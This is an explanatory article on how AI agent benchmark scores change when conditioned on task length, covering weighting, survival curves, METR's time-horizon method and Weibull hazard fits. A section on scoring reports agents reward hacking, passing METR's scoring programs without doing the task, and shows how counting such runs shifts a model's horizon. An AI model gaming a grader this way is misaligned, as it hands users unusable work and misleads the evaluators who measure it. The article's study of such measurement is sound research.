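# Conditioning AI evaluation results on task horizon

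## What it means to condition a result on task horizon

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and using the output to choose what to do next. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, and usually publish the share of tasks an agent completes. Conditioning that result on task horizon means calculating the success rate separately for tasks, or runs, of different lengths. The horizon is whichever measure of length researchers use to group them, and plotting the success rates against it gives the agent's success curve.

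Two hypothetical agents attempt a benchmark of 80 short tasks and 20 long ones. Agent A solves 90% of the short tasks (72) and 10% of the long ones (2). Agent B solves 80% of the short tasks (64) and 50% of the long ones (10). Both score 74% overall, so a leaderboard would list them as equals, although B solves five times as many long tasks.

The average is a weighted sum:

$$\bar{S} = \sum_h w_h \, S_h$$

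Here $S_h$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of horizon $h$, and $w_h$ is the share of the benchmark's tasks that have this horizon, so the weights add up to 1. The benchmark's creators set these weights through their choice of tasks. With equal numbers of short and long tasks, A would score 50% and B 65%. With nine short tasks for every long one, A would score 82% and B 77%. If $w$ is the share of short tasks, A's lead over B is $0.10w - 0.40(1-w)$, or $0.50w - 0.40$, which is zero when $w = 0.80$. The agents therefore tie at 74% only because 80% of the tasks are short. The limitations section of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop-computer workflows from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, warns that aggregate scores may depend on the current task mix.

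If the two agents face the same tasks, reweighting can change their order only if their success curves cross, because an agent that leads at every horizon leads under any weighting. No set of weights is neutral. A firm that mostly assigns long jobs can use its own weights, but it needs the success rate at each horizon, which it can't recover from the 74%.

Sorting also makes the estimates less precise because each group has fewer tasks, and only twenty are long. If we treat the tasks as random draws and the two agents' outcomes as independent, B's 40-point lead on long tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, and A's 10-point lead on short tasks has one of about 6. B's lead is fairly secure, but A's could be noise, so the order may not actually reverse.

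### Four kinds of length

"Long horizon" has no settled meaning. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities the term can refer to, including the number of separately checkable milestones, the depth of the chain of dependent stages, and how much earlier history the model can see. For sorting results, the most important distinctions are among human time, designed length, observed length and the evaluation limit.

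An everyday web task shows all four. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, which takes at least eight actions, from search to checkout. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Quantity | What it measures | Fixed before the run? | Buying headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long a skilled person needs | Yes | 5 minutes |
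| Designed length | Steps or stages that the experimenter builds into the task | Yes | 8 actions |
| Observed length | Steps or time that the agent actually used | No, the run produces it | 23 actions |
| Evaluation limit | The cap at which the evaluator stops the run | Yes | 30 actions |

Human time is a property of the task, though in practice it is an estimate. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators independently timed each task, and each gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints. An error in it can put a task in the wrong length class, but the error is the same for every agent.

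Designed length depends on what the experimenter counts as a step. Peng and colleagues point out that a single shell command may change hundreds of files, while tracking down one difficult bug may take many turns. They also contrast a hundred independent renames with a migration that runs through a database schema, its storage layer, the programming interface and the client. The renames are more work, but each stage of the migration builds on the one before. When a task wasn't designed to have a particular length, the length of a reference solution can be used instead. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an environment for testing interactive assistants, uses the number of actions in the best available reference solution rather than the number the tested model took.

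Observed length, by contrast, depends partly on the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A long run may therefore only mean that something went wrong. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that observed length reflects both task difficulty and the agent's behaviour. If agent A buys the headphones in 9 actions and agent B in 23, the same purchase counts as a short run for A and a long one for B. The weights in the formula then differ between the agents, so one agent can score higher in every length class yet lower overall.

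Evaluators choose the evaluation limit, which may apply to steps, tokens or time and may vary from task to task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, gives each task its own timeout, and *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) lists timeouts from 900 to 7,200 seconds for the 30 hard tasks. Changing the limit can change the result without changing the task's human time or designed length. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent had to file a reimbursement claim for a conference trip by reading the policy, collecting receipts from email, checking them against bank records and filling in a form. The run took 493 steps under a limit of 500. At step 290 the agent was still entering the general information at the top of the form, so a limit of 300 would have stopped it with almost nothing to submit.

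### Hazard, survival, censoring and pass^k

A success rate by task length shows how often runs failed but not when. To measure when they failed, analysts use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or, in this case, an agent's failure.

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If 40 runs reach step 6 without failing and 4 of them fail there, the hazard at step 6 is 10%. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) uses a "conditional pass rate", the share of runs reaching a segment of a task that pass it, which is one minus the hazard for that segment.

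The survival curve plots the probability of not yet having failed against time or steps. Each point is the product of the conditional pass rates up to then. With a hazard of 10% at every step, survival after three steps is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

Censoring means that observation ends before the event has happened. If an evaluator stops a run at minute 10 and it has not yet failed, we know only that any failure would have come later. Suppose ten runs start on tasks that no agent can finish within twenty minutes. Two fail in the first ten minutes, which leaves survival at 80%. Four of the other eight then reach a ten-minute limit and stop. Of the four that continue, one fails in the second ten minutes, a hazard of 25% for that interval. Estimated survival at twenty minutes is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Cruder methods give 70% if the analyst counts the stopped runs as survivors, 30% if the analyst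 counts them as failures, and 50% if the analyst excludes them.

The 60% is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each run for as long as it was observed. It relies on the assumption that the stopped runs would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful if the evaluator set shorter limits for easier tasks, because the runs still under observation are then the ones on harder tasks.

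Whether a stopped run is censored depends on the question. Most benchmarks score it as a failure, so it is not censored when calculating the success rate. It is censored when measuring the time an agent needs to finish, which is why *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of command-line agents, cautions that its recorded durations, which include timed-out runs, do not measure time to successful completion. The event can also be something other than a failed task. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), the event is an agent claiming a smaller reward early instead of waiting through 20 steps for a larger one, and agents that wait until the end are censored at step 20.

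The last quantity, pass^k, is the probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed, so it concerns repetition instead of time. *$\tau$-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced it for work where consistency matters. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, pass^3 is 0.8³, or about 51%.

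Averaging success rates across tasks before computing pass^k also gives the wrong result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that one has to compute pass^k for each task and then average with the chosen weights. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another half the time. Its pass^2 values are 100% and 25%, which average to 62.5%, whereas squaring the pooled success rate of 75% gives about 56%.

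### If every step carries the same risk

The simplest model of a success curve assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake sinks the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length $H_s$ at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

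$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it can complete tasks of about 693 steps half the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though per-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point and scores on a benchmark of very short tasks would hardly change. The feasible length also depends on the required success rate. If the 99% agent must succeed 80% of the time, it can handle only about 22 steps.

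These two agents succeed 90% and 99% of the time at 10 steps, 37% and 90% at 100 steps, and almost 0% and 37% at 1,000 steps. The gap grows from 9 to 54 percentage points and then shrinks to 37, while the ratio between the two success rates keeps growing. Ordinary compounding can therefore widen the gap on longer tasks, so a widening gap is not evidence that the weaker agent has special trouble with long work. Peng and colleagues treat $p^n$ as a null model to test results against, rather than as a description of how agents behave. In their example, a coding agent that manages each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four in about 41% of attempts. If it completes all four in only 10%, compounding alone doesn't explain the result. The later repairs may have been harder, or the agent's earlier edits may have interfered with them.

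Curves of this form never cross, because the agent with the higher $p$ leads at every length. The model therefore can't fit both A and B, since A leads on short tasks and B on long ones. Suppose that all the short tasks have one length and all the long tasks another. A long task would need about 22 times as many steps as a short one to explain A's drop from 90% to 10%, but about 3 times as many to explain B's drop from 80% to 50%. Both agents attempt the same tasks, so at least one agent's risk per step must differ between short and long tasks.

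### Differences that change with length

An asymmetry here is a difference between two systems or groups that changes in size or direction with the horizon. Agents A and B are the simplest example. Agents can also be compared by reducing each curve to a single length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this with its time horizon, which is the time a task takes a human at the point where an agent's fitted success curve crosses one half. This makes agents easy to rank but leaves out how steeply each curve falls around that point.

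Human time is a poor axis for comparing agents with people if it comes only from people who completed the task. People then succeed at every length by construction, so a human success curve means little. Giving people and agents the same tasks and the same time limit avoids this problem. An agent might then do better than people when both have half an hour but worse when both have eight hours.

Action counts are hard to compare across domains, since ten actions may be a long task for a robot arm and a short one in a web browser. InteractiveWorld therefore rescales length within each family of tasks, so that the shortest reference solution counts as 0 and the longest as 1. Readers can then compare how steeply success falls with length in different families, but they can no longer tell how long a task at 0.5 is.

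Only the hazard distinguishes early failure from late failure. Suppose two agents each survive 20 steps in half of their runs. All of the first agent's failures happen in the first two steps, perhaps because it misreads the instructions. The second agent fails in about 3.4% of its surviving runs at every step. If both patterns continue to step 40, the first agent still survives in half of its runs, but the second survives in only a quarter. The remedies also differ. Checking the agent's plan after step 2 would catch every failure of the first agent but very few of the second's.

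## Benchmarks that sort success by human task time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI performance based on how long tasks take humans. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare and new models soon solve nearly everything on an old benchmark. They tested 12 leading models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 170 tasks and expressed each model's ability as an amount of human working time.

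### How METR calculates a time horizon

The shortest 66 tasks are single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One 9-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. A program scores every attempt.

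METR first times professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and get broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the $n$th root of the product of their $n$ times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. One very slow person therefore raises the estimate less than they would raise an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates.

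METR then runs each agent on every task several times. It made about eight runs per task in the original study and six by 2026, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeds only if it reaches a threshold that METR sets from human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's results. METR's formula is equivalent to this one:

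$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of success on a task with human time $t$. The fit estimates each agent's 50% time horizon $h$, the task time at which the odds are even, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling task length halves the odds, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

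Some tasks are similar, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the margin of error, Kwa and colleagues resampled families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work for two hours. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with this horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

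### The 50% and 80% horizons of one model

Setting $p$ to 0.8 in the formula gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. The 80% horizon is almost 11 times shorter, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons only four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for earlier models, so Opus 4.5's curve is flatter than theirs.

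An agent's 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same fitted curve. In a January 2026 note on limitations, METR explained that this curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom independently, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon rises from two hours to three because it starts to solve some very long tasks, and the fitted $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.6. Its 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 18, even if it does no worse on any short task. The Decoder observed that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models and concluded that the model mainly excels at longer tasks. But the similar 80% horizons don't by themselves show that it gained almost nothing on short tasks.

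The formula also extends the curve past the longest task, which takes 30 hours, and puts Opus 4.5's 20% horizon at about 52 hours. The model's actual success rate on tasks of about half an hour is a better measure of whether it has become more reliable at that length. METR's note suggests a more flexible curve as a remedy.

### Growth in the horizon and the limits of the task suite

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days. They trusted the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an easier suite of tasks raises every model's horizon together.

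In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228 in the suite. METR also switched evaluation software, but most of the changes in the estimates came from the new tasks and from chance. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
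| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Estimates for old models fell and estimates for recent models rose, so progress appeared faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The task mix can therefore change an estimated growth rate, just as it can change an average score.

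Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The table shows the values from before the correction.

A larger problem is that a horizon can be measured only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact. METR called the suite nearly saturated in its February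 2026 progress report, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even the less noisy part of the record doesn't determine future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, compares four statistical models that fit about equally well. The models give similar estimates of past growth but very different forecasts.

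Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

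The 16-hour warning applied to the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Longer tasks make it possible in principle to measure longer horizons, but they don't change results from the older suite, so the interval for Opus 4.6 is still wide. Longer tasks also make human time harder to measure, since someone has to pay several people to work for days on a task they may not finish.

### Tasks of the same length that differ in kind

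The November update also contains results that task length doesn't capture. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program finds correct. This method is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

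Of the two judgement results, the one on the philosophical task is stronger because it has a human comparison. For the evaluation designs, we would need to know how often a person with the same instructions and a fixed amount of time produces something useful. If people rarely do, the models' failure is weaker evidence of a problem specific to AI.

Kwa and colleagues had already found a difference of this kind in 2025, when they rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed. Among tasks that took humans the same time, models did worse on the messier ones, so human time doesn't capture everything that affects success. However, performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

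### Why equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains

METR's curve rests on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their first model lets difficulty rise at different rates at different lengths:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

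Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of agent $j$, and $\beta$ is a slope that all agents share. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and require only that it never decreases.

Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around $f$, and allows related tasks to be unusually easy or hard together. The model comes from item-response theory, a set of methods that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers. To test whether the added flexibility helped, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a model fitted to the other four. Both models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

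The fitted $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for agents than a 2-minute one. An agent's horizon is the human time at which its ability matches the difficulty, so a small gain in ability can increase its horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range.

As a hypothetical example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of human time within the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling above it, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes then takes about 0.33 units of difficulty, while a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes about 3.3. An agent with a 3-minute horizon would already succeed on 46% of 30-minute tasks, but an agent with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on only 16% of 5-hour tasks.

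Nguyen and Fithian divide the issue into two questions. The first is whether human time predicts success in a given range. If two agents have very different horizons but almost the same success rates at every task length between those horizons, the difference in horizons means little. The second is whether the relation between time and difficulty stays the same across ranges. If it doesn't, a tenfold increase in time corresponds to different increases in difficulty depending on the range. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall but less well in the 2-to-30-minute range.

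This mainly affects older models. The spline changes the estimates most for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The growth trend is more secure. When Nguyen and Fithian plot their estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$, directly and rescale them, the points almost coincide with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But they warn that the line may not stay straight beyond the current tasks. If there is another flat stretch at 50 or 100 hours, horizons could jump there without much gain in ability, and a steep stretch could hide a real gain.

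### Errors in human time

The human task times in Time Horizon 1.1 are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not obtain reliable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, the time typically comes from about four attempts, some of which failed.

Leaving out failed attempts biases estimates of human task time downward. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours, but if the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least four. This is censoring of human attempts rather than agent attempts. The bias affects long tasks more than short ones. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 272 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed, compared with 13 of the 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds.

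*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, estimates that taking failed human attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

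Errors in human task times can change the slope of the horizon trend if they vary with task length. ErnestScribbler names one such error that the public data can't rule out: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and measured horizons would grow too slowly. Kwa and colleagues met a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from public code repositories. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. The human times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may understate the time a contractor needs, especially for easy tasks, which would lower the horizons of weaker models most and make growth look faster.

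How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave people tasks from METR's repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held more generally, a five-hour horizon would correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's work.

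One of Witkin's main objections in *Against the METR graph* is to the people METR chose to time. He says that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that it has been less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because its testers lack the context that people have in their daily jobs. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

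Witkin's complaint is about small samples and unrepresentative testers, and ErnestScribbler's results show that the second problem is more serious. Including the uncertainty in the human times, which is greater when only a few people attempt a task, widens the horizons' confidence intervals by just 14%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against a claim such as "this model can do five-hour tasks" than against the claim that horizons have grown exponentially.

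### How scoring changes results on long tasks

Agents sometimes earn a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

For most agents, the way cheating runs are scored affects only a few results. For an agent near the top of the suite, it can determine the horizon, because nearly all the remaining failures are on a small number of long tasks. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks an agent succeeds without cheating in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%, and that its $\beta$ is 0.6. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 40% and the formula gives a horizon of about 8 hours. If the cheating runs are dropped, the rate is 50% and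 the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is about 31 hours.

METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a much wider spread. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Only the lowest is below 16 hours, where METR's warning begins.

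How to score runs in which the agent cheats depends on what the horizon is for. If the goal is to estimate how often the agent will deliver usable work, cheating should count as failure. Estimating what the agent could do if it tried honestly is harder, because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. Dropping these runs works only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping them makes the horizon too long.

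METR turns continuous scores into successes and failures, so an agent that gets most of the way to the threshold counts the same as one that did nothing. A partial-credit score would distinguish the two, but it could stay level as tasks get longer while the completion rate falls sharply. For example, if the reimbursement claim from OSWorld 2.0 is treated as four stages, an agent that completes each stage 90% of the time, independently of the others, will on average complete 90% of the stages but finish the whole claim only 66% of the time. With 20 such stages, it would still complete 90% of them on average but finish the whole task only 12% of the time.

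Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. Code may pass the automatic tests even if a colleague would send it back.

### Human time in other kinds of work

Human time predicts AI success better in some domains than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 METR study that found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such domains the success curve may be nearly flat, which makes its 50% point a poor guide to what an agent can do. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

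Researchers have a simpler human-time scale for desktop work. OSWorld 2.0 has two annotators per task, which is enough to separate a ten-minute workflow from a two-hour one but too few to show much about how completion times vary between people. It is therefore safer to sort results into broad time classes than to report a precise horizon in minutes.

The largest reported gap is between METR's tasks and work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart as about four hours. From figures the companies published, he estimates that AI's 80% horizon on their real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives horizons 41 times as long as the Google estimate and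 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate.

Part of this gap may come from whose time is measured. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of people who know the code, they aren't comparable with METR's contractor times. Dividing the gap by the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues measured between these groups would shrink it to about 2 to 8 times. That ratio comes from a small set of METR's own code changes and may not apply to research at OpenAI or Google, but even dividing by 18 leaves a shorter horizon for real work.

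## Survival models fitted to success curves

METR's logistic curve shows how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer, but not why it falls. Survival analysis suggests a reason if we treat the time a human needs for a task as a period the agent must get through without failing. An eight-hour task then exposes the agent to eight hours of risk, and the success curve becomes a survival curve. Its shape indicates whether the risk of failure grows, shrinks or stays the same as the task goes on.

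### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this kind. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with human time $t$:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, which equals $\ln 2/\lambda$. This is the $p^n$ model with human minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour fails in about 1.15% of its surviving runs during each human-minute. It completes 84% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

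Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

The model has a single parameter, so the 50% horizon fixes all the others. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon must be

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

for every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in Kwa and colleagues' data, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. They measured 15, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

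Ord's explanation for the constant hazard is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. The subtasks don't need to be equally long. The model only requires that a 60-minute task be as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. If this is right, he adds, agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed subtask could still complete the whole task.

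Ord acknowledged that the evidence was thin. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, and he called for a formal comparison. However, Kwa and colleagues at METR had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard, which the exponential assumes, predicts a factor of about three. The gaps are all larger than predicted, so noise is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single gap.

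### Hamilton's Weibull fits

The Weibull curve is the standard next step in survival analysis. It has a second parameter, the shape $\kappa$, which lets the hazard change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

and the hazard at time $t$ is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. A shape above 1 means that the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. A shape below 1 means that it falls, so an agent that has got far into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time $t$ doubles.

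Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data in a January blog post. He began with Peto's paradox. Whales have about a thousand times as many cells as humans but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large, long-lived animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models show anything similar over longer tasks.

All the models Hamilton tested had a shape below 1, and so did people. The leading models fell between 0.6 and 0.9, while people were at about 0.37. He interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas an AI model keeps a higher background rate of random failure throughout. He found no relation between a model's size and its shape. Larger models did better because their hazard was lower overall, not because it fell faster.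 When he reran the analysis on 3 February with new METR data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall error level as people, but people still had the lower shape.

These results persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He changed his mind because every model's shape was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He summarises the agents' shapes as clustering around 0.6, the bottom of the range that Hamilton gives for leading models. The choice of value matters because at 0.9 the hazard falls by only 7% per doubling, and Ord's original model would still be a fair approximation.

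Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. The almost 11-fold gap between the two horizons would correspond to a shape of about 0.48. Hamilton's fit instead put the model with the other agents, which puzzled Ord, who suspected noise. METR's regularization mistake, corrected a month after Ord's post, may also have contributed. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake made every fitted curve too shallow, which widened the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons for strong models.

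Hamilton's finding that models improve through a lower overall hazard is consistent with the nearly identical growth of the 50% and 80% horizons. Cutting the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by that same factor only if the hazard is constant. An extra paragraph in the web version of Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) wrongly extends this to curves of any shape. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, halving the hazard at every point lengthens every horizon by a factor of $2^{1/0.6}$, or about 3.2, and cutting the hazard by about a third is enough to double them.

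A shape below 1 also doesn't imply that the hazard falls during any individual task. Ord's 2025 essay points out in a footnote that a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same pattern.

### A person and an agent with the same 50% horizon

If Hamilton's Weibull shape parameters are right, a person and an agent with the same 50% horizon have different success rates at other task lengths. The table below compares the two, with a constant-hazard agent for reference. Its values are calculated from the Weibull formula, not measured.

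| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Person (shape 0.37) | Agent (shape 0.6) | Constant hazard (shape 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| One-quarter | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 31% | 20% | 6% |
| 16 times | 14% | 3% | almost 0% |

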